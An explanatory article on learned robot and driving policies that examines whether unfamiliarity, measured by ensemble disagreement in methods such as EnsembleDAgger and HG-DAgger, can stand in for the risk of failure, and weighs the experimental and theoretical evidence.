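# Familiarity as a measure of risk for learned policies

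## Learned policies, unfamiliar states and the meaning of risk

A policy is a function that takes what a system observes and returns the action the system performs next. A robot arm's policy might take camera images and joint angles and return small movements of the gripper. A car's policy might take distances to the lane edges and return a steering angle. Engineers used to write policies by hand. In robotics, they now often fit them to recorded data instead, usually as deep neural networks, and the result is called a learned policy.

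Learned policies tend to work in situations that resemble their training data and to fail in situations that do not. Working out how dangerous a situation is can be very hard, but a computer can fairly easily measure how far it departs from the training data, and designers can use that measurement to estimate the danger. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) proposed this idea for robots that learn from an expert. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a real car and described it as "approximating risk with familiarity".

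A state is the whole situation at one moment. For a car, it includes the car's position and speed, what is around it and how slippery the road is. An observation is the part of the state that the sensors pick up. A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

### How a policy learns from demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task. The expert is often a person at the wheel or at a remote control, and the recording pairs each observation with the action the expert chose. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, training adjusts the network until its output matches the expert's action as closely as possible across the recordings. (Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, adjusts a policy towards actions that earn a higher reward.)

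Cloning treats control as ordinary supervised learning, which promises good results when new examples are drawn independently from the same source as the training examples. That condition fails here because each of the policy's actions moves the car and so changes what the cameras show next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a clear case in the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned policy often got stuck right against an obstacle because the demonstrations contained no examples of getting out of that position.

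Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. Ross and colleagues give a bound of T²ε for cloning, because the first mistake may come at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps after it. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the two figures are 0.1 mistakes and 10. The bound is a worst case, but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

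The field calls this compounding error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the observation to Pomerleau's 1988 work, at the start of imitation learning. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems with continuous actions, such as steering angles, that are hard for any smooth, deterministic imitator. The imitator's errors during execution exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the systems damp out disturbances when left alone. With discrete actions, such as chess moves, the growth is at most polynomial.

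Cloning still works, despite their result, if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. In their simulations, executing a short sequence of actions, a "chunk", before consulting the policy again also helped. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for one error to cause another. The drawback is that the robot acts for longer on an old observation.

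### DAgger: labels where the learner goes

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues showed this in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. They trained a policy to steer from the game images by imitating a human driver. Adding more of the driver's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and none included a recovery from the edge.

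Their remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It runs in a loop:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and training produces a first policy.
2. That policy runs (in some versions the expert takes over at random for a share of the steps), and the computer stores the states it reaches.
3. The expert supplies the correct action for each of those states.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, training starts again on the whole collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

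The training data therefore come to include the states the policy reaches through its own mistakes. After 15 rounds, each adding about one lap of new data, the policy never fell off the floating track.

DAgger also has a better guarantee than cloning. The extra cost compared with the expert grows as uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states the learner reaches, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But u may be as large as T when one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for cloning. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Physical AI*, that the guarantee rests on assumptions that a finite dataset may not meet.

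A more immediate problem for a physical machine is safety during training. Kelly and colleagues point out that the loop compromises it by giving a half-trained policy partial or full control of a car or a robot arm. Somebody or something has to decide when the learner may act, and unfamiliarity was first used as a measure of risk to make this decision.

*Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) lists the current remedies for states missing from the demonstrations: expert labels on the learner's states, noise injected while the expert demonstrates, human interventions during deployment, and monitors that flag states a policy can no longer handle. The first three widen the range of states in the data, and monitors are for the gaps that remain. Some gaps come from changes in the environment rather than the policy's errors, as when somebody moves the camera or swaps the cup for a taller one. Researchers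 describe such inputs as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike what the training distribution produces. Anyone using the term needs to specify how the input differs, because a scene can have ordinary objects but novel lighting.

### Risk and familiarity are different quantities

Writers on safe learning use "risk" for many things, among them the variance of a reward, the violation of a constraint and the number of crashes. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, mapped 72 papers and found no general definition. For judging whether a policy should act, the useful quantity is the probability that it fails if it acts from the present state:

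risk(s) = P(the policy fails within H steps, given that it starts in state s)

Here H is the time limit. Risk is one minus the probability of success from a particular starting state. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses success probability to evaluate robot policies. When some failures are worse than others, each counts in proportion to its severity, so a scraped bumper counts less than an injured pedestrian.

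In the driving task of Kelly and colleagues, a car must weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. The policy receives the car's position, heading and speed, its distances to the lane edges and its distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane. Suppose the car is travelling at 5 metres per second, 12 metres behind an obstacle. One policy changes lane in good time and crashes from this state once in 100 tries. Another, fitted less well to the same demonstrations, turns late and crashes 30 times in 100. If the road were icy, the first policy might crash 20 times in 100, even though its observations would be the same. The risk therefore depends on the policy and the environment as well as the state, such as whether the car is 6 or 12 metres from the obstacle.

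Unlike risk, familiarity depends only on the training data and the part of the state that the sensors report. If the demonstrations contain a thousand passes at about this distance and speed, the situation is familiar whether the policy is good or poor and whether the road is dry or icy. Deleting those passes from the comparison set, without changing the trained policy, makes the situation unfamiliar but does not change the risk. Familiarity therefore indicates risk only to the extent that the two are correlated.

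Villalobos-Arias and colleagues call an action an exploration risk only if the agent has little knowledge of that action in its current state and the result is undesirable. An unfamiliarity score can indicate only the first condition.

### Why designers want a substitute

Risk can be estimated directly by running the policy many times from each kind of state and counting the failures. A policy that fails once in a thousand rollouts needs about ten thousand rollouts to show ten failures, and the count strictly applies only to that version of the policy. On real hardware, as Gao and colleagues note, every attempt uses up time, equipment and human supervision, and a failure may break something or leave the robot stuck, while with a car nobody wants to collect the data.

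A second approach is to measure how close the system is to a failure state and keep it a safe distance away. Menda and colleagues regard this as the ideal, but it usually requires a model of how the system moves and of where the dangerous states are. Designers who train a policy from demonstrations often have neither.

An unfamiliarity score needs only the demonstrations and the trained network, which are already available, so it requires no examples of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that also need no such examples. They detect inconsistent behaviour and deviations in the progress of the task.

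### Uncertainty, scores and alarms

A familiarity score can respond to two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data, and more data would reduce it. For example, a policy trained only in summer has no basis for its steering on snow. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity that remains no matter how much data is collected. If expert drivers pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, more recordings will not make the next driver's choice predictable. Unfamiliarity is a form of epistemic uncertainty, so a score that also rises with aleatoric uncertainty will flag ordinary situations as suspicious.

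There are two common ways to compute a score. One measures the spread in the outputs of an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. Where training data are plentiful, the models give similar answers, and five of them might propose steering angles of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3 degrees. Where data are missing, training does little to make the models agree, and they might propose −8, 1, 4, 12 and 15 degrees. The other way uses an embedding, the vector of internal activations by which a network represents an input. The score is the distance between a new input's embedding and the stored embeddings of the training data.

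A score triggers an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. An alarm on a rollout that would have succeeded is a false alarm, and a failed rollout with no alarm is a missed failure. Suppose three rollouts fail, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four succeed, with scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.45 gives one false alarm (the success at 0.5) and one missed failure (the failure at 0.3). Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all three failures but raises the number of false alarms to two.

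Each threshold makes a different trade-off, so researchers often report a figure that does not depend on one. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. The three failures and four successes in the seven rollouts make 12 pairs. The failures at 0.9 and 0.6 each score higher than all four successes, and the failure at 0.3 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by ten would not change it. It therefore does not measure calibration, such as whether rollouts that score 0.6 fail 60% of the time.

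### The policies and tests of current robotics

Much of the recent evidence concerns policies that generate actions by sampling. A diffusion policy starts from a random sequence of actions and removes the noise step by step until a plausible sequence remains. A flow-matching policy learns a velocity field that turns random noise into an action sequence; the robot model π0 does this in ten steps. Both kinds of policy can represent the choice between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, whereas a network trained to minimise squared error may average the two and steer towards the obstacle. For the same reason, two samples from a diffusion or flow-matching policy can differ widely even in a familiar state.

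A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) lists π0 and its successor π0.5 among the VLAs that produce actions by flow matching.

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Liu, Zhu and colleagues released it in *LIBERO* (2023), with 50 human demonstrations for each task. Leading models now succeed so often on it that their average scores barely differ, and *See What Matters* (2026) warns that such averages can hide how fragile a model is. This is partly because the usual test repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes to the objects' starting positions.

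Zhou and colleagues tested larger shifts. The success rates of π0 and OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, fell from above 90% to zero once an object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. When the researchers removed the target object, a policy still reached for the object's usual position and closed its gripper on air.

Newer models can hold up much better under other kinds of change. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies the original tasks along seven factors, including camera position and the wording of the instruction, to make 10,030 tasks. NEO-VLA scored 89.7% on these tasks, compared with 95.3% on the original LIBERO, according to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026).

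## The argument that unfamiliar states are risky, and its first tests

The basic version of DAgger tosses a weighted coin at each step to decide whether the half-trained learner acts, so the learner may get control just as it is about to do something dangerous. SafeDAgger, a later variant, compares the learner's proposed action with the expert's. In its idealised form, it lets the learner act only when the difference between them, called the discrepancy, is below a fixed limit. Menda and colleagues argued that no fixed limit suits every state. A steering error of three degrees is harmless in the middle of an empty road but may cause a crash beside a wall. A limit strict enough for the wall would give the learner too little freedom on the empty road.

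The limit should therefore tighten as the system gets closer to a failure, and EnsembleDAgger estimates that closeness from unfamiliarity.

Researchers had already built learners that give up control when they are uncertain. In Confidence-Based Autonomy (Chernova and Veloso, 2009), the learner could ask for a demonstration when its confidence fell too low. According to Kelly and colleagues, the threshold was three times the average distance between neighbouring points in the dataset. In *DropoutDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) estimated the learner's confidence with dropout, switching off random parts of a single network and comparing the resulting outputs. In *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) learned a threshold on predictive uncertainty above which a human or a conventional controller takes over. EnsembleDAgger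 followed a few months later and explained, assumption by assumption, why such uncertainty should track danger.

### From expert caution to a rule for the learner

The argument runs as follows:

1. Experts prefer to avoid failure states and rarely go near them.
2. States unlike those in the demonstrations therefore tend to lie closer to failure.
3. The outputs of an ensemble vary more in unfamiliar states, so their variance, the learner's doubt, can stand in for closeness to failure.
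4. The closer a state is to failure, the less the action taken there may differ from the expert's.
5. The permitted discrepancy should therefore shrink as doubt grows.

If an expert is cautious, the states it doesn't visit tend to be more dangerous than the ones it does, but not all of them are dangerous. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible states, 100 of them close to a failure, and the expert visits 200 states, only 2 of them close to a failure. Then 98 of the 800 unvisited states are close to a failure, which is about 12%, compared with 1% of the visited states. The other 88% of the unvisited states are not close to a failure, so a rule that treats every unfamiliar state as dangerous will mostly raise false alarms.

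The inference fails when the task takes the expert close to danger, as when a drone has to fly through a narrow window. Menda and colleagues call the states where this happens "bottleneck" states, and list "the conflation of safety and familiarity" among the problems left for future work. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) later kept ensemble variance as a measure of novelty and estimated risk separately.

Menda and colleagues fitted several models to eight points on a wavy curve to check that an ensemble's variance grows away from the data. Their reference was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data but which requires a lot of computation on large datasets. An ensemble of ten networks trained with ordinary squared error looked more like the Gaussian process than a network with dropout did, and took an eighth as many training passes. The comparison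 was made by eye on one-dimensional data without noise, so it gives only modest support for the same claim about camera images.

EnsembleDAgger turns the argument into two conditions. The learner acts only if

(mean action of the ensemble − expert's action)² ≤ discrepancy limit, and

variance of the ensemble's actions ≤ doubt limit.

If either condition fails, the system carries out the expert's action. With several action dimensions, the first line uses the squared length of the difference. A discrepancy limit that falls smoothly as doubt rises would match the argument more closely. Menda and colleagues experimented with one but settled on two constants because these are easier to interpret. They also assume that the expert mostly has one preferred action in each state.

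Removing the doubt limit gives SafeDAgger's rule, while removing the discrepancy limit lets the learner act whenever its networks agree, however far their action is from the expert's. Menda and colleagues expected the second rule to be safer, since networks that agree have usually been trained on similar states and learned the expert's action there. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses the rule with both limits as the baseline for a new method, with standard deviation in place of variance.

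### The pendulum and the HalfCheetah

Menda and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated inverted pendulum, which a motor has to stabilise. The pendulum's state consists only of its angle and speed of rotation, so the researchers could draw a two-dimensional map of a rule's permitted set, meaning all the states in which the rule lets the learner act. The expert was a mathematical control law. Because the motor is weak, even the expert can recover only from some states, and a training run counted as a failure if the pendulum left those states.

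In one experiment, the researchers adjusted the limits before every round so that the doubt condition and the discrepancy condition, each used alone, permitted the same share of the map. The doubt condition permitted states close to those the expert had already labelled. The discrepancy condition permitted scattered patches, some of them in dangerous regions, where the learner's action happened to match the expert's by chance. Such a match gives little assurance of safety, because the learner may be badly wrong a moment later. Under the doubt condition, the learner carried the pendulum to the edge of the familiar region and the expert then took over. The expert's new labels came from just beyond that region, and the learner became able to stabilise the pendulum alone from a much larger set of starting states.

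A second experiment kept the limits fixed, as a practitioner would have to. Over six rounds and 30 repetitions, the doubt condition produced no failures, while both settings of the discrepancy condition produced some. The stricter discrepancy limit led to fewer failures but also less learning.

That comparison somewhat favors the doubt condition, because the discrepancy condition's permitted sets were many times larger and so allowed its learners to act in many more dangerous places. Also, 180 training runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%, assuming the runs are independent and share the same rate. The learning result is harder to explain away, since the learner did better when it was allowed to act in fewer states.

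The other test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 18 observed quantities and six controls. The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the score was the distance covered. The learner, an ensemble of five networks, trained for seven rounds, each adding one run of up to 100 steps. Menda and colleagues tried a range of limits, repeating each setting 100 times, and measured how well the learner ran alone and how well the learner and expert ran together during training. For the same loss in the joint score, the doubt condition produced a learner with a higher score of its own than the discrepancy condition did. Using both conditions always raised the joint score, but the resulting learner outscored the doubt condition's learner in only one of the five settings, and only slightly.

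HalfCheetah has no strict notion of safety, so this experiment measures lost distance and does not directly measure failures. Menda and colleagues also attribute their results partly to the task meeting their assumptions about risk. The experiments therefore support the rule for tasks where experts keep a margin of safety, but do not show how many real tasks are like that.

### HG-DAgger and the calculation of doubt

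Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) for human experts. When control switches back and forth at random, a driver's steering only sometimes has an effect. The car then feels as if it responds late, and the driver may start to overcorrect, which spoils the labels. In HG-DAgger, the learner controls the car until the driver judges the situation unsafe and turns the wheel to take over. The computer records labels only while the driver steers back to safety, and the driver then returns control with a button. Kelly and colleagues rule out the method for tasks where people cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

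During this training, the computer logs doubt but doesn't use it to decide who drives. The logged values are used afterwards to estimate where the finished policy can be trusted. Kelly and colleagues give two reasons to expect poor driving where doubt is high. The policy has had little training in those states, and they are probably more dangerous for any driver, because experts tend to avoid danger.

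They define doubt as

doubt(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂

where o is the observation and C is the covariance matrix of the actions that the ensemble's networks propose for it. The diagonal of C holds the variance of each action separately. The double bars stand for the ordinary length of a vector, so with two actions, doubt is the square root of the sum of the two squared variances.

For example, three networks might each output a steering angle and a speed. In a familiar state, the angles are 2, 3 and 4 degrees, and the speeds are 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 metres per second. The angles differ from their mean by −1, 0 and 1, so their variance is 2/3, or about 0.67 (dividing by the number of networks). The variance of the speeds is about 0.0067, so doubt is √(0.67² + 0.0067²), or about 0.67. In an unfamiliar state, the angles are −6, 3 and 12 degrees, and the speeds are 3.0, 4.5 and 6.0 metres per second. The variances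 are 54 and 1.5, and doubt is about 54.

Almost all of that figure comes from the steering, and only because the angles are in degrees. Converting them to radians divides the steering variance by about 3,300 and leaves the speed variance as it was:

| State | Steering (degrees) | Speed (m/s) | Doubt with degrees | Doubt with radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2, 3, 4 | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 0.67 | 0.0067 |
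| Unfamiliar | −6, 3, 12 | 3.0, 4.5, 6.0 | 54 | 1.5 |
| Networks differ on steering | −6, 3, 12 | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 54 | 0.018 |
| Networks differ on speed | 2, 3, 4 | 3.0, 4.5, 6.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

When steering is measured in degrees, a difference in steering looks far more serious than a difference in speed, and in radians the order reverses. A threshold of 0.1 on the radian scale would let the car continue while its networks' steering angles differed by 18 degrees. Dividing each action by its typical variation in the demonstrations makes doubt independent of the units. But somebody still has to decide how much a difference in speed should count relative to one in steering, and the demonstrations alone cannot determine that.

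### A threshold from the driver's interventions

EnsembleDAgger did not include a method for choosing the doubt limit. Kelly and colleagues set it from the driver's interventions. The computer logs the learner's doubt each time the driver takes over, and the limit is the mean of the last quarter of the log. For example, if the driver takes over eight times, at doubts of 4.0, 3.1, 3.5, 2.2, 1.8, 2.0, 1.3 and 0.9, the limit is the mean of the last two, 1.1. The mean of all eight would be 2.35. The method uses only the late interventions because by then the learner is close to the finished policy.

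The method is appealing because it needs no crashes and the driver was going to intervene anyway. But because the threshold is a mean, it permits some states that the driver considered unsafe. In the example, the driver thought the situation unsafe at a doubt of 0.9, yet a threshold of 1.1 permits that state. Unless the logged values are very lopsided, roughly half of the interventions used to set the threshold will fall below it. The log also leaves out the doubts at which the driver was content to let the car continue, so it contains no direct information about false alarms. And as the learner improves, interventions become rarer, which leaves fewer of the entries that matter most.

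### Results inside and outside the permitted set

Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold in simulation with the finished policy. They started the car from random states within a fixed range and compared the states below the doubt threshold (the estimated permitted set) with those above it.

| Starting states | Collisions per 1,000 m | Road departures per 1,000 m | Mean length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
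| Inside the permitted set | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.63 s |
| Outside the permitted set | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.74 s |

Collisions were about 12 times as frequent when the car started outside the set, and road departures about 20 times as frequent. The car had a collision about every 1,650 metres from familiar starts and every 133 metres from unfamiliar ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the exact ratios deserve little weight because Kelly and colleagues give no event counts or error bars. The two rates inside the set are identical to three digits, which suggests that they are based on the same number of events, and perhaps on very few.

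The researchers also drew risk maps for a policy trained on their test car, which drove on a real surface among simulated obstacles. The maps mark a point as safe or unsafe according to the policy's doubt along curved paths through the area. With the learned threshold, the safe area roughly matched the free road. At three times the threshold, the maps showed dangerous areas as safe, and at one third, they showed safe road as dangerous. Across 40 random arrangements of obstacles, the learned threshold was close to the best possible value on every measure of accuracy they tried.

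Doubt is calculated from variances, so tripling the threshold allows the networks' proposals to spread only about 1.7 times as widely. A fairly small change in disagreement therefore separates a useful map from a misleading one.

The maps also test something narrower than risk, because the correct answer for each point depended only on whether it lay off the road or inside another car, not on the policy's actual failures. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that some free points are already too close to an obstacle to avoid a collision. The maps establish only that doubt rises near obstacles and road edges, where no demonstration goes.

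### Whether the unfamiliar starts were harder for any driver

The comparison of starting states fits the argument, but the choice of those states leaves the cause of the difference unclear. The car could start up to 6 metres to either side of the median, pointing up to 15 degrees left or right, at 4 to 5 metres per second. The road had two 3-metre lanes. If the median is the line between them, the road extends 3 metres to each side, so half the range of sideways starting positions is off the road.

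The demonstrations mostly kept to the road, so starts beside it probably had high doubt and fell outside the permitted set. In those starts, the car is already off the road before the policy acts. Some starts on the road also leave little time to turn. If the car is 2.5 metres from the median, travelling at 5 metres per second and pointing 15 degrees outwards, its centre crosses the edge in about 0.4 seconds unless it turns. Even a skilled driver might leave the road from there.

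The condition on obstacles is also puzzling. As printed, it requires the next car in both lanes to be less than 8 metres away, although the obstacles in training stood about 30 metres apart. Two cars parked side by side would leave a gap no wider than the moving car. A policy that started every run in front of such a barrier could hardly average 1,650 metres between collisions, so the condition is probably a misprint. Without the correct version, readers cannot tell how many starts were so close to an obstacle that a collision was inevitable.

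Kelly and colleagues describe the range as conservative. They restricted it to keep unrealistically dangerous states out of the comparison, but they may not have restricted it enough. If the unfamiliar starts were harder for everyone, that would support the claim that experts avoid dangerous places. It would be much weaker evidence that high doubt identifies the places where this particular policy is badly trained, and a simple rule based on distance to the road edge might have sorted the starts just as well.

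Running the human driver from the same starts would help separate the two explanations. If the driver also crashed 12 times as often from starts outside the permitted set, difficulty would be enough to explain the difference. If the driver did equally well from both groups, the policy's lack of training would be the likely cause. The distinction matters for an alarm because handing over control helps only if whoever takes over can still avoid the crash.

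### An assumption under which distance bounds the loss

The experiments show a correlation in a few tasks, but a guarantee needs an assumption that connects distance with danger. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) supply one in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step of their model, an agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Some actions may cause a catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm. The agent never observes the probability of catastrophe and learns only from the mentor's answers.

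Their assumption, "local generalization", is that for any two inputs x and x′

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe at this step, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs, and L is a constant. This means that an action the mentor chose in a similar situation is almost as safe as the one the mentor would choose now. Suppose the mentor showed how to steer 12.5 metres behind an obstacle and the car is now 12 metres behind one, with everything else equal. If L is 0.02 per metre, repeating the earlier action adds at most 0.01 to the probability of catastrophe.

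The algorithm keeps a weighted collection of candidate policies and uses it to propose an action. It then searches the stored inputs for which the mentor chose that action. If the nearest one lies within a set radius r of the current input, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and stores the answer. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights up to date.

Any action the agent takes without asking is the mentor's action for an input at most r away, so it adds at most L · r to the probability of catastrophe. It adds nothing if the mentor would have chosen the same action, so the total added probability is at most the number of mistakes times L · r. Over T steps with inputs of n dimensions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected number of mistakes grows at most as T^(1/(2n+1)), while the algorithm sets r to shrink as T^(−2/(2n+1)). The bound therefore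 shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Over a long enough run, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks for help also falls towards zero.

The guarantee also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. (In one version of the theorem, the inputs must also not be too concentrated.) Plaut and colleagues prove that without a learnable class, an agent that asks for help on only a vanishing share of steps can face almost certain catastrophe, even when local generalization holds. The same can happen without local generalization. To prove this, they construct a case with one short interval of inputs in which the mentor acts differently and any mistake is fatal. An agent that rarely asks will probably never ask inside that interval, and will sooner or later act wrongly there.

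This result differs from the argument for EnsembleDAgger because local generalization does not imply that unfamiliar states are dangerous. It limits the loss when a similar case is on record, but the limit becomes uninformative at long distances. If L is 0.02 per metre, the limit for an input 60 metres from its nearest neighbour is 1.2, which is no restriction because a probability cannot exceed 1. The agent asks for help there because it lacks evidence of safety.

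The loss is also measured relative to the mentor. If the mentor would crash one time in five on an icy road, the agent can crash just as often without breaking the guarantee.

The algorithm checks the proposed action as well as the input. If the mentor passed a similar obstacle on the left and the agent proposes passing on the right, the agent has to find a nearby case in which the mentor went right. Low doubt doesn't provide this check, because networks can agree with each other and still be wrong about what the expert would do. EnsembleDAgger's limit on discrepancy guards against this during training, but it requires an available expert. A policy that runs alone with HG-DAgger's threshold can check only the doubt.

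*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to agents whose actions change which states come next. The agent gets a single run without resets, and the paper compares its rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. As the run gets longer, the agent's average shortfall per step goes to zero, as does the rate at which it asks the mentor for help.

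Plaut and colleagues also defend the assumption that similar cases carry similar risk. On an X-ray, a spot of 3.1 millimetres probably carries about the same cancer risk as a spot of 3 millimetres. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, size alone would be a poor description, and a better encoding would place the two cases far apart. This defence depends on choosing an encoding whose distances already reflect differences in risk before anyone uses them to judge risk. The agent does not need to know the encoding or the constant L, but it needs correct distances to its nearest neighbours. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has yet built.

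The number of dimensions is a further obstacle. The driving policy in HG-DAgger observes seven numbers. With n = 7, a run must be about 33,000 times longer to halve the 2024 bound on the extra probability of catastrophe, and about a billion times longer to halve the bound on the rate of questions. These are worst-case figures, and starting with a set of recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of questions considerably. But camera images have many thousands of dimensions unless a network first compresses them.

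## Measuring unfamiliarity by disagreement between models

EnsembleDAgger and HG-DAgger both treat disagreement between networks as a sign of unfamiliarity, which works only if training allows the networks to differ where data are missing.

A modern network has so many weights that many different settings of them reproduce the expert's actions in the demonstrations. These settings usually also give similar outputs on observations close to the recorded ones, because a small change in the input tends to change the output only a little. Far from the recordings, the training loss doesn't constrain the output, which depends heavily on the random weights from which training started. If the demonstrations contain obstacles 10 and 12 metres ahead, separately trained networks will probably agree on what to do about one at 11 metres, but they may differ widely on what to do about a fallen tree if the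 demonstrations contain none.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted small networks to points on a curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. They trained networks from different random seeds and found that their predictions differed most where data were scarce.

The pattern is less certain in large policies. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, call disagreement an indirect signal of what the demonstrations cover. They note that ensemble members often converge to similar functions, so they may agree on new inputs too. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) points out differences between established measures of uncertainty and the variance of ensembles whose networks have more parameters than the data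 can determine.

### Splitting the variance

A policy that samples its actions has a spread of its own, even without an ensemble. To separate that spread from disagreement, suppose each of M members gives a distribution over steering angles, and that member m's distribution has mean μₘ and variance σₘ². Pick a member at random and draw an angle from it. The mean result, μ̄, is the average of the μₘ. The mean squared result is the average of σₘ² + μₘ², since a variance is a mean square minus a squared mean. Subtracting μ̄² gives the total variance:

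total variance = average of σₘ² + (average of μₘ² − μ̄²)

The part in brackets is the variance of the members' means. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, treat it as the epistemic uncertainty, because more data would bring the members together. The average of the members' own variances is the aleatoric uncertainty. For three members steering in degrees:

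| Situation | Members' means | Variance within each member | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar straight road | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.007 | 1.007 |
| Familiar obstacle with room on both sides | −1, 0, 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 100.67 |
| Unfamiliar obstacle | −12, 0, 12 | 4 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The total is almost the same for both obstacles, but more demonstrations would help only with the unfamiliar one. HG-DAgger's doubt measure uses only the variance of the means, since each of its networks outputs a single action.

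Depeweg and colleagues also give a version that uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. They subtract the members' average entropy from the entropy of their combined prediction to get the epistemic part. They tested this on 750 points that each followed one of two curves at random, with fewer points towards the right. The epistemic part rose as the points thinned out, while the aleatoric part depended on the distance between the two curves.

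Another of their tests shows that disagreement depends on more than the amount of nearby data. In wet-chicken, a simulated system, an agent that crosses one edge of the area jumps to the opposite edge. The data were scarcest in one corner, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in a different corner, by the edge where the jump happens. The motion is harder to learn there, so the same amount of data leaves more uncertainty about it.

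### Separate starts, resampled data and dropout

Most deep ensembles follow the recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Each member trains on the whole dataset, with its own random initial weights and its own random ordering of the examples. The recommended default is five members. Training time, memory and run-time computation grow in proportion to the number of members.

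Each network in the recipe outputs a variance as well as a mean, and training minimises

log(σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

where y is the recorded value. Predicting a large variance softens the penalty for an error but makes the logarithm larger. On 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, this gave better uncertainty estimates than the spread of networks trained with squared error. The comparison concerned total uncertainty, including the noise, so it does not count directly against doubt, which ought to ignore noise.

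Bootstrapping makes the members differ by giving them different data. Each member trains on N examples drawn at random from the N available, with repeats allowed. The chance that a draw leaves out a particular example is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%, so a member trained from 50 demonstrations sees only about 32 different ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their networks worse, and that random starting weights already provided enough variety. In robotics, *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) nevertheless describes bootstrapped ensembles as the most widely used way to estimate the uncertainty of a robot's actions. With few demonstrations, members may disagree in states that the full dataset covers well, because some of them never saw the relevant example.

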